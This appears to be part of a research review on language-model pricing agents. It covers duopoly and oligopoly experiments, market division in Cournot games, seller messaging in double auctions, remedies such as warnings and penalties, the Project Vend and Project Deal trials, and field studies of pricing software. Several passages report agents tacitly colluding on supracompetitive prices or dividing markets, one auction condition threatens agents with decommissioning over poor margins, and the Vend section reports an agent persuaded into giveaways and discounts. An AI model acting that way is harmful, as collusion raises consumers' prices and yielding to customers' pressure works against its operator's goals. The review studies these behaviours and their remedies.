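The ranking fits the model, but prices 10% above the competitive level do not require collusion. A myopic seller's most profitable price rises with its rival's price. A patient seller that knows this will charge more than the competitive price of $1.47 to raise its rival's price. With this demand formula, the patient seller's best price is about $1.64 and the myopic seller's best reply is about $1.55. The average is then 8% above the competitive price, without any threat of punishment. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent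 charged about $1.65 and the myopic one $1.60.

The effect of unequal data has a similar explanation. In the detailed run, the agent without rival data settled on $1.60 early and ignored its rival's attempts to raise prices. The better-informed agent then undercut it at $1.55, close to the best reply of $1.53. The model does not clearly predict this outcome, because at a discount factor of 0.95, a 3% chance of detecting an undercut is enough to sustain the monopoly price. A drop in an agent's own sales is also a good clue that its rival has cut its price. The agent without rival data called leaving its price unchanged "a cautious approach", but unwillingness to experiment is not the same as risk aversion.

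Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient agent with a Q-learning program. These pairs never converged. By the last round, the lower of the two prices was 2% above the competitive level when the program had stopped learning, and 8% above it when the program was still learning.

A check with GPT-5-mini complicates the conclusion that differences between sellers weaken collusion. Over five runs per condition, two patient agents charged an average of $2.31, while a patient agent and a myopic one averaged $2.00, and a pair with unequal data averaged $2.09. The mismatched pairs' lower prices were more profitable, however. If both sellers charge $2.31, each earns about 24 per round, barely more than the 22.3 at the competitive price. If both charge $2.00, each earns about 33, close to the monopoly maximum of 33.8.

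Two myopic GPT-5-mini agents made the opposite mistake and priced too low, averaging $1.05, a price at which each earns a profit of only about 2. A seller maximizing only current profit should still charge $1.47 if its rival does. GPT-5-mini may have treated patience as a cue to price high and impatience as a cue to price low, without working out what either implied for profit.

### Three, four and five sellers

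Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents. They report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level, but measure all three against the two-seller competitive price of $1.47, even though the competitive price falls as sellers join the market. In the next table, the columns to the right of the average price follow from the demand formula. The last column gives the discount factor that would sustain the monopoly price if every seller detected and punished undercutting.

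| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Share of the gap | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 73% | 0.39 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 100% | 0.49 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 42% | 0.56 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 26% | 0.62 |

Measured against the correct benchmarks, prices were 46% above the competitive level with three sellers, 23% with four and 15% with five. Five sellers found it harder to agree on a price, and their markets never converged. Their $1.51 figure is the average of the lowest price in the final round, so typical prices were higher.

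The three-seller result doesn't fit a simple decline in prices as the number of sellers grows. The three agents charged almost exactly the monopoly price, while pairs priced below the monopoly level. One possible reason is that the monopoly price in the three-seller market is $2.00, a round number that separate agents can easily choose without communicating. Multiplying all prices and costs by 3.2, as Fish and colleagues did in their duopoly, would move the monopoly price to $6.40 and show whether the agents still charged it.

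Impatience cannot explain the lower prices with four and five sellers, because the prompt set a discount factor of 0.95, far above what even five sellers would need to sustain high prices. Agents in the larger markets wrote more about undercutting and races to the bottom, which suggests uncertainty about rivals. However, the agents' written explanations are weak evidence of what caused the prices.

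The choice of model can matter more than the number of sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) ran four-seller markets with inexpensive models from four companies, set to reason as little as possible. Each type of market had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The profit column shows how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured. The last column covers all the markets that included a given model.

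| Sellers | Average price | Share of profit gap | Rounds in which the model mentioned a price war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.91 | 79% | 4% |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $2.29 | 72% | 26% |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | $1.51 | 24% | 53% |
| Four GPT-5 nano | $2.62 | −15% | 4% |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% | – |

Four Claude agents captured most of the monopoly gain, so prices can be high even with four sellers. The table also shows that DeepSeek wrote about price wars most often and had the lowest prices of the four single-model markets, while Claude rarely mentioned price wars. This makes it less likely that worry about price wars keeps prices up.

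Opening prices explain more. Every Gemini agent opened at $3.00 and every Claude agent at $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and largely stopped falling, except in four of the 20 Gemini markets, where they stayed at $3.00 and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. After round 30, Gemini and Claude agents cut their prices in response to only about a fifth of new undercuts. Their high prices lasted mainly because rivals seldom undercut them.

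Mixing models did not significantly lower profits overall. Sellers captured 31% of the profit gap across all mixed markets, compared with 40% in single-model markets. But mixing models affected how profits were divided among them. Gemini tended to hold the highest stable price, and Claude and DeepSeek earned more by charging a few cents less.

### Identical goods and the design of the agent

In the main market studied by Bichler and colleagues, two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer, with ties split equally. Undercutting is therefore much more tempting than in the earlier duopoly, where products differed and a seller kept some customers even if its rival charged less. The one-shot equilibrium price is at or just above cost.

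Bichler and colleagues compared two ways to build a pricing agent. A single-price agent reads the raw history of the market, including its rival's prices, and sets one price each round. A distribution agent reads a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 rounds and assigns probabilities to 21 possible prices. A program then draws a price from those probabilities each round. Each kind of agent competed against a copy of itself. Consumers kept 15% of the total surplus when single-price agents competed and 95% when distribution agents did.

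Bichler and colleagues changed one feature of the single-price agent at a time in the market with differentiated products, with five runs per version. Replacing the single price with a distribution left prices near the monopoly level, so the probabilities themselves were not the main reason the full distribution design lowered prices. Hiding the rival's prices and summarizing the history each cut the price increase above the competitive level by roughly half. The full distribution design reduced that increase to 13% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

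The information agents received also changed what they wrote about. When they saw raw histories and rival prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed the rival, whichever form the output took, compared with 3–6% when they saw summaries and rival prices were hidden. This fits Keppo and colleagues' finding that prices fall when one seller lacks data, although the prices in both studies could also reflect how easily agents form a stable habit from the information they receive.

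To describe how distribution agents adjust, Bichler and colleagues fitted a formula that scores each price k as

S = v − a·f − b·max(0, k − m).

Here v measures recent profit at that price, f measures recent failures, and m is the price the agent has used most often lately. The last term penalizes only prices above m. The full formula also keeps part of the agent's previous distribution, so prices change gradually. The fitted value of a was close to zero, so the downward drift came from a reluctance to try higher prices rather than from a reaction to failed ones. A seller afraid of losing customers should also avoid prices that have recently failed to sell, so this reluctance may not be caution.

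### Competition with standard learning algorithms

Standard learning algorithms are a useful comparison for language-model agents because they adjust prices by a fixed statistical rule. Bichler and colleagues tested seven of them in every pairing, including each algorithm against itself. One of the seven, UCB, gives extra weight to prices it has rarely tried. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price after 10 million rounds. Five of the seven pairings with UCB also ended near that price, but when UCB was paired with itself, prices stayed close to the maximum.

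These results also show that a long-run goal is not enough to produce high prices. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, optimizes cumulative profit, yet five of its seven markets became competitive. The single-price language-model agents had a similar goal but received different information and used it differently.

When every firm in a market used an algorithm that learns only from its own profits, the market typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to converge. Distribution agents exploited this delay, earning 71–72% of all profit over 2,000 rounds against four such algorithms, mostly by charging less than their rivals. A firm could therefore have good reason to adopt a language-model agent even if the agent never raises prices.

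The advantage depended on having a slow opponent. Some algorithms use the rival's price to calculate what every possible price would have earned. In an illustrative run, one such algorithm stayed just below a single-price agent's high price and took 71% of the profit. The agent stopped charging the high price after about 200 rounds.

The single-price agent raised prices quickly against a very predictable opponent. Bichler and colleagues paired it with a rule that raised its price by one step after each round with a sale and lowered it by one step after each round without one. From round 3, the agent matched the rule's price exactly. Both then sold in every round, so the rule kept raising its price, and both reached the maximum allowed price by round 21.

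### Setting a high price and undercutting it

In one 300-round run that combined the two designs, prices ended near the maximum rather than halfway between high and competitive levels. A single-price agent faced a distribution agent that updated every round, and each saw the other's prices. For the last 100 rounds, the single-price agent charged the maximum. The distribution agent matched it in about two-thirds of those rounds and took every customer in the rest by charging one step less. Together they earned 98% of the monopoly profit, and the distribution agent received 66% of it.

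When the distribution agent could not see its rival's price, it learned from its own sales that high prices still worked. The single-price agent repeatedly set a high price, undercut its rival to win customers, and then raised its price again. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern anchor-and-harvest. The average price was lower than in the first run but still well above the competitive level, and the distribution agent earned 71% of the profit late in the run.

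In any single round, charging one step below the maximum price was safer than holding the maximum. One step was only about 5% of the profit margin. In the run with visible prices, the single-price agent could have charged one step less and sold to at least half the customers every round, which would have more than doubled its profit if its rival had not reacted. Staying at the maximum makes sense only if an agent expects undercutting to lower future prices or has not noticed the gain.

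Each mixed market was run only once, and the seller that undercut varied with the design, the information and the model. In larger markets, three single-price agents averaged a price of 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, while four settled at the maximum of 0.36. These runs do not establish an effect of market size, but they are another reason not to expect prices to fall steadily as sellers join.

Firms may also tune their agents' prompts to increase profit. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that automatic prompt optimization made high prices more stable than a default prompt did. The optimized prompts included rules to keep a steady discount relative to the rival and to avoid ties. An agent with these prompts may seem to fear a price war when it is only following instructions that led to higher profits in earlier trials.

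### Dividing a market

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing products between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two firms choose how much of two products to sell, a setting economists call Cournot competition. The price of each product was 100 − Q/2, where Q was its total quantity. Each firm could make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product was different for each firm.

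In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444. If each firm instead makes only its cheaper product, the best output is 60 units per firm, the price is 70 and each firm earns 1,800.

The 2025 revision of the study tested six models, each only against copies of itself. In a detailed run with GPT-4.1, each agent ended up with one product to itself. Consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay, was 27% below the equilibrium level. Dividing the market completely would lower it by 33%.

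Some specialization makes sense when production costs differ. But GPT-4.1 also divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50, where specializing gains little efficiency. Lin and colleagues note that the agents never resumed making a product they had dropped. If its rival had kept producing 60 units, a firm that resumed production would have raised its profit in that round from 1,800 to 2,000.

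Lin and colleagues interpret staying out as a sign that the agents expected retaliation. They did not test this by forcing an agent to re-enter and observing the response, so it remains a guess. An agent's notes could also have led it to treat the abandoned product as unprofitable and never check again.

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) provides some evidence that low production is not due only to poor arithmetic. GPT-4 chose how much to produce and invest in single-product markets. Its choices were nearly optimal against programs that played the equilibrium or responded optimally to recent production. It produced less against other GPT-4 agents, and prices sometimes reached about twice the equilibrium level. Its investment choices, which affected its own costs, stayed closer to optimal than its production choices.

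### Sellers that can exchange messages

The agents in these markets could communicate only through their prices or quantities. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let sellers write to each other. Five sellers valued each unit at $80 and five buyers valued it at $100. In each of 30 rounds, a program matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices and set the trade price halfway between them. The main agents ran on GPT-4.1.

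Dividing the sellers' total profit by the average profit per trade gives a rough number of trades, out of a possible 150.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure for high margins | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
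| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Messages led sellers to ask for higher and more similar prices, but did not clearly help them. The uncertainty ranges for trade prices and profits overlap with and without messages, and sellers with messages earned less on average. They seem to have held out for better prices and lost sales.

The study treats prices above $90 as supracompetitive. But with five identical sellers and five identical buyers, any price between $80 and $100 balances supply and demand. The $90 midpoint is a reasonable convention, though a price of $91 is not by itself evidence of market power.

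A risk-averse seller should ask for less to improve the chance of a sale, so the messages seem to have moved sellers away from caution. The pressure condition is harder to interpret because its prompt included a message from the chief executive saying that management tracked the average price of completed trades and would decommission an agent with poor margins. An agent that took this threat seriously would hold out for high prices even if it rarely sold anything. Holding out could therefore be a cautious response to the threat, although it looks like a willingness to gamble on each sale.

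*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, October 2026) reports pilots with a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, in a duopoly that used the prompts of Fish and colleagues and in a double auction with seller messages and pressure for high margins. In both markets, new agents with no history of collusion also did not compete by default.

### Attempts to lower the prices

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, September 2026) compared three remedies in the same duopoly, using DeepSeek-V3.1 with the profit and undercutting prompts described earlier. Each combination of prompt and remedy had seven runs.

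| Remedy | Price, profit prompt | Price, undercutting prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 |
| Warning about a regulator | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 |
| Penalty for high prices | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 |
| Third seller with random prices | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.39 |

With the profit prompt and no remedy, prices were 57% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The warning reduced this to 24% and the penalty to 8%. The third seller drew its prices from a narrow range around $1.47, and the two agents responded by pricing below the new competitive level of $1.39. Part of the drop in the agents' prices came from having another seller in the market, which lowers the competitive price from $1.47 to $1.39.

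The agents did not know the penalty rule, so it could influence them only by lowering their profits. In each round, a program subtracted φX from a seller's profit. X was a running total of past overcharges that decayed by 10% a round, and φ was a detection probability that rose when prices stayed high. Two sellers that kept charging the monopoly price would eventually lose about 16 of their 34 in profit per round, leaving them with less than the 22.3 they could earn at the competitive price.

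The undercutting prompt already produced prices below the competitive level, so a remedy that lowered all prices would have hurt the sellers in those runs without correcting a high price. The warning and the penalty raised these prices slightly, but with only seven runs in each group, this could be chance.

Instructions against collusion have had mixed results elsewhere. When Keppo and colleagues added such an instruction to GPT-5-mini's prompt, the average price set by two patient agents fell from $2.31 to $1.04, close to cost. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable improvement from a written ban in the two-product market introduced by Lin and colleagues. In the same market, rules with automatic sanctions reduced severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, with 90 runs per condition.

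The difference may come from how easily an agent can tell what the ban requires. In a pricing duopoly, "do not collude" clearly suggests lowering the price. In the two-product market, concentrating on the cheaper product can be good business as well as a way to divide the market. A direct comparison would have to use the same model and the same ban in both markets.

Deshpande and Jacobson required only the largest firms to choose the most profitable response to recent output. Prices returned close to the competitive level, even though language-model agents still ran the smaller firms. To use this remedy, a regulator would need to know enough about demand and costs to compute that response.

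### Risk attitude is still untested

Keppo and colleagues changed the agents' patience and information directly, and Bichler and colleagues changed what agents could see and how they answered. None of the pricing, quantity-setting or double-auction experiments appears to have assigned agents a risk attitude or measured one with lotteries before the market opened. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) came close in method, since it trained agents toward particular preferences and then tested them in a duopoly, but moral preferences change which outcomes an agent values, not how it ranks gambles over money.

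Hiding a rival's prices creates uncertainty, and a risk-averse seller should be less willing to charge a high price when unsure that the rival will match it. A risk-neutral seller with a poor forecast of the rival's response would also lower its price, unless the prompt stated the true chance of a match.

Garra's penalty could provide a cleaner test if the fine were random. The program subtracted the expected fine in every round, which removed the risk. Suppose a seller who keeps the monopoly price faces a stated chance of losing her entire profit at the end of the run, while a seller at the competitive price keeps all of hers. If her rival always matches her price, a risk-neutral seller should choose the monopoly price when that chance is below 34%. A risk-averse seller with r = 0.5 should choose it only when the chance is below 19%.

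If the program took the same percentage of her profit for certain, both sellers would switch to the competitive price at 34%. An experimenter could therefore compare the certain deduction with the random loss at 25%. A risk-neutral agent should keep the monopoly price in both cases, while an agent with r = 0.5 should keep it only when the deduction is certain.

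## Trials and pricing systems outside the laboratory

Language-model agents have run shops and traded people's belongings for real money, but none of these trials appears to have measured the agents' attitude to risk or assigned them one. The trials are better evidence of how agents handle customers, costs and instructions. Economists have studied pricing software in real markets, but mostly older kinds that do not use language models.

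### A shop that lost money

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the prompt set profit as the goal and included a warning that the shop would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

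The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came from metal cubes, which the agent priced without any research and sold for less than it had paid. The agent also gave away items, including a tungsten cube, and let customers talk it into discounts. One was a 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. A 25% discount causes a loss on any item marked up by less than a third.

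Caution might lead a seller to cut a price to make a sale more likely, but it does not explain giving items away or quoting prices without knowing the cost. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Agents in some of the bargaining experiments were similarly agreeable.

The agent also missed an easy profit. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six-pack cost $15 online, but the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Even if there was a risk that the customer would back out and leave the shop with drinks it could not sell, the order would have been profitable on average, ignoring labor and delivery, as long as the chance of payment was above 15%. An extremely cautious shopkeeper, with constant absolute risk aversion of 0.1 per dollar, would have needed a 78% chance of payment,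 but could have removed the risk by asking for payment in advance.

The bankruptcy rule makes any caution the agent shows in running this shop hard to interpret. Suppose the shop has $100 left and would earn another $500 on average if it stayed open. A deal with an even chance of gaining $150 or losing $110 is profitable on average, but the loss would close the shop and forfeit the $500. A risk-neutral agent should therefore refuse the deal, and an observer who did not know the shop's balance might mistake the refusal for risk aversion.

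### Better tools and an onion contract

The shop did better in a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that by December 2025 it had expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks had become rare. The agent could see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it research prices and delivery times before answering a request, and this research tended to raise its prices.

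These changes gave the agent better information and procedures, not a different attitude to risk, so the improvement suggests that many of the early losses were errors. The cause of the improvement is hard to isolate, though, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the prompts together, and employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

Anthropic also added a second agent as the shop's chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The executive agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. One of its messages banned prices with a margin below 50%. Someone who saw only the shop's prices might attribute the effects of that rule to the selling agent's own preferences.

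The closest thing to a choice under risk was an employee's request to fix a price for onions delivered in January. The executive agent proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would pay the customer the difference if the January price was higher, and the customer would pay the shop if it was lower. The agents canceled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

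The agent had chosen $0.65 as the middle of a supplier's price range of $0.50 to $0.80. If the January price fell in that range, the shop could gain or lose up to $60, and its average gain would be zero if every price in the range was equally likely. A risk-averse shop would have asked for a higher price to take the risk. The proposal is therefore slight evidence against caution, but the agents may not have noticed that they were offering to gamble, since their messages described the contract as a way to buy in bulk.

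Andon Labs has since opened Andon Market, a public shop in San Francisco also run by a Claude-based agent. The agent received $100,000 and a lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Prices seemed steep to The Star's reporter (*What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, 2026). The shop was still unprofitable in September, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

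The shop's high prices and slow sales may not reflect a willingness to take risks, because profit is only part of its purpose. The agent is instructed to turn a profit, but the founders also want to find out what it can and cannot do, and a worker quoted in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) said, "We're not pushing sales."

### Agents that bargained for employees

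In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace for *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what prices. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and bargained with the other agents without further human input. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

The company ran four versions of the market in parallel, with 782 deals in all, but carried out the trades from only one. Two versions used Claude Opus 4.5 for everyone. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku.

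| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The average price was about $20, so the price effects are around 12–13%. These estimates may be somewhat high, because they cover only completed deals and Opus may have found better trading partners. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

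Opus probably did better because it bargained better or judged more accurately what buyers would pay. A difference in caution would not easily explain its advantage, because a less cautious seller holds out for a higher price and sells less often, while Opus sold at higher prices and, if anything, more often.

Some employees told their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price they paid as buyers. Sellers who gave this instruction received about $6 more per item, mostly because they had set higher asking prices in their interviews. The employees chose their own instructions, so this comparison is weaker than the one between models, which Anthropic assigned at random.

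Employees hardly noticed when they had the weaker model. They rated the fairness of its deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is balanced, and Opus's deals at 4.05. A client whose agent was too cautious might not notice either, since she would see the deals it made but not the better prices it could have held out for.

### Older pricing software in the field

Firms rarely disclose whether they use AI to set prices (Adams, Liu and Miller, 2026, *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*). *The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates adoption from US job postings between 2010 and early 2024. It classifies postings that mention pricing and require AI skills as AI pricing jobs. These jobs rose from 0.12% of all pricing jobs in 2010 to a peak of 1.61% in 2021, then fell to 1.34% in early 2024.

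Firms that increased this share also tended to raise their markups. An increase of one percentage point between 2010 and 2023 was associated with about 0.26% of extra markup growth. The link was clear only among medium-sized firms. This association does not prove that the software raised markups, and the measure misses firms that buy pricing software from outside vendors.

This is not evidence about language-model agents, because the list of AI skills includes machine learning, neural networks and chatbots but does not name language models, and the data end before firms could have used them widely for pricing. Adams and colleagues explain the higher markups with a model of a single firm that uses AI to learn about demand. In that model, markups rise without collusion or any change in attitude to risk.

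*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence of an effect on competition, from German petrol stations, although the software it studied was not a language model either. Pricecast Fuel, one product known to be on sale in Germany, used neural networks to set prices from data on past sales, rivals' prices and conditions such as the weather. The researchers could not observe which stations had adopted such software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behavior, such as faster responses to rivals. Most of these changes occurred in mid-2017, around the time the software became widely available.

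To separate the software's effect from other differences between stations, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it to predict adoption at each station. In a 2023 article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, report that adoption raised profit margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, in which case they rose by almost 40%. The 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues had smaller estimates of 9% overall and 28% for pairs of stations.

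Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. A change in caution is therefore an unlikely explanation, because a monopoly station also faces uncertain demand and its prices should have changed too. In markets where every station adopted, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately but no more likely to follow an increase. This pattern resembles the enforcement found in GPT-5.2's profitable high-price sessions more than a general habit of charging high prices. The evidence is less direct than in the laboratory, because nobody forced a station to cut its price.

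### Airlines and a resale platform

Some companies reportedly use generative AI to set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports Delta's announcement that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares.

Both papers mention these cases as background and rely on other authors for them, so the papers are weaker evidence than the companies' own documents would be. The papers also leave the software's role unclear. "Generative AI" could mean a language model that chooses the fare, or one that only summarizes market data for another program. In January 2026, Keppo and colleagues judged language-model pricing too recent for large-scale study with public data.

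### Why prices rarely reveal a risk attitude

Laboratory experimenters know an item's value, its cost and the agent's instructions. Outside the laboratory, a researcher often sees only the price. Take the earlier seller who makes one final offer to a buyer with a value between $0 and $1. If the item costs her c instead of nothing, her best price is

(1 − r + c) / (2 − r).

A price of $0.60 is optimal both for a risk-neutral seller with a cost of $0.20 and for a risk-averse seller with r = 0.5 and a cost of $0.40. A researcher who does not know the cost cannot tell from the price which type of seller set it.

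The marketplace for Anthropic's employees avoided part of this problem because the interviews recorded sellers' minimum prices. But an agent's choices also depend on its beliefs about later offers. Suppose an agent can accept $50 now or wait for a possible $65 offer, with no sale if that offer never comes. The table shows how likely the $65 offer must be before waiting is better.

| Seller's minimum price | Risk-neutral agent | Agent with r = 0.5 |
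|---|---|---|
| $10 | 73% | 85% |
| $30 | 57% | 76% |

An agent that accepts the $50 when the chance is 65% looks risk-averse if the minimum is $30, but not if it is $10. Even with a minimum of $30, a risk-neutral agent would accept if it mistakenly believed the chance was only 50%.

Users' instructions can also affect prices. Petrol station owners could tell their pricing software to protect market share or set a minimum price. In other firms, a manager makes the final decision. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites hotel software that only recommends room prices. The posted price may therefore reflect the manager's caution instead of the software's.

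To estimate an agent's risk attitude, a researcher would need the full prompt, the model version, the cost of each item, the cash balance and a record of any changes people made. Rejected offers matter as much as completed deals, because they show what the agent gave up. The agent should also state its estimated chance of a sale before each decision.

Even complete records would be more useful alongside a deliberate test. Suppose a case of drinks costs a shop $60 and has an 80% chance of selling for $100 and a 20% chance of spoiling. The experimenter tells the agent these chances and offers insurance that pays $60 if the drinks spoil. The insurance pays out $12 on average, so a risk-neutral agent should buy it for $10 but not for $15. An agent that repeatedly paid $15 would be giving up expected profit to avoid risk, provided it understood the terms and the loss could not bankrupt the shop.

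### Competition authorities

Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that competition law in most jurisdictions did not prohibit a firm from adopting pricing software on its own, because authorities look for communication between competitors. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* quotes a senior US Justice Department official who warned in 2025 of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* quotes Daniel Glad, the department's acting deputy head of criminal antitrust enforcement, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" and that a company lacks a serious compliance program if nobody there understands its pricing technology.

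Neither quoted remark is a claim that high prices are illegal when firms have made no agreement. The Justice Department sued RealPage, which makes pricing software for landlords, over the sharing of information between competitors. For software that reaches high prices without such sharing, Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test it in simulated markets before firms use it, and flag programs that punish a rival's price cuts.
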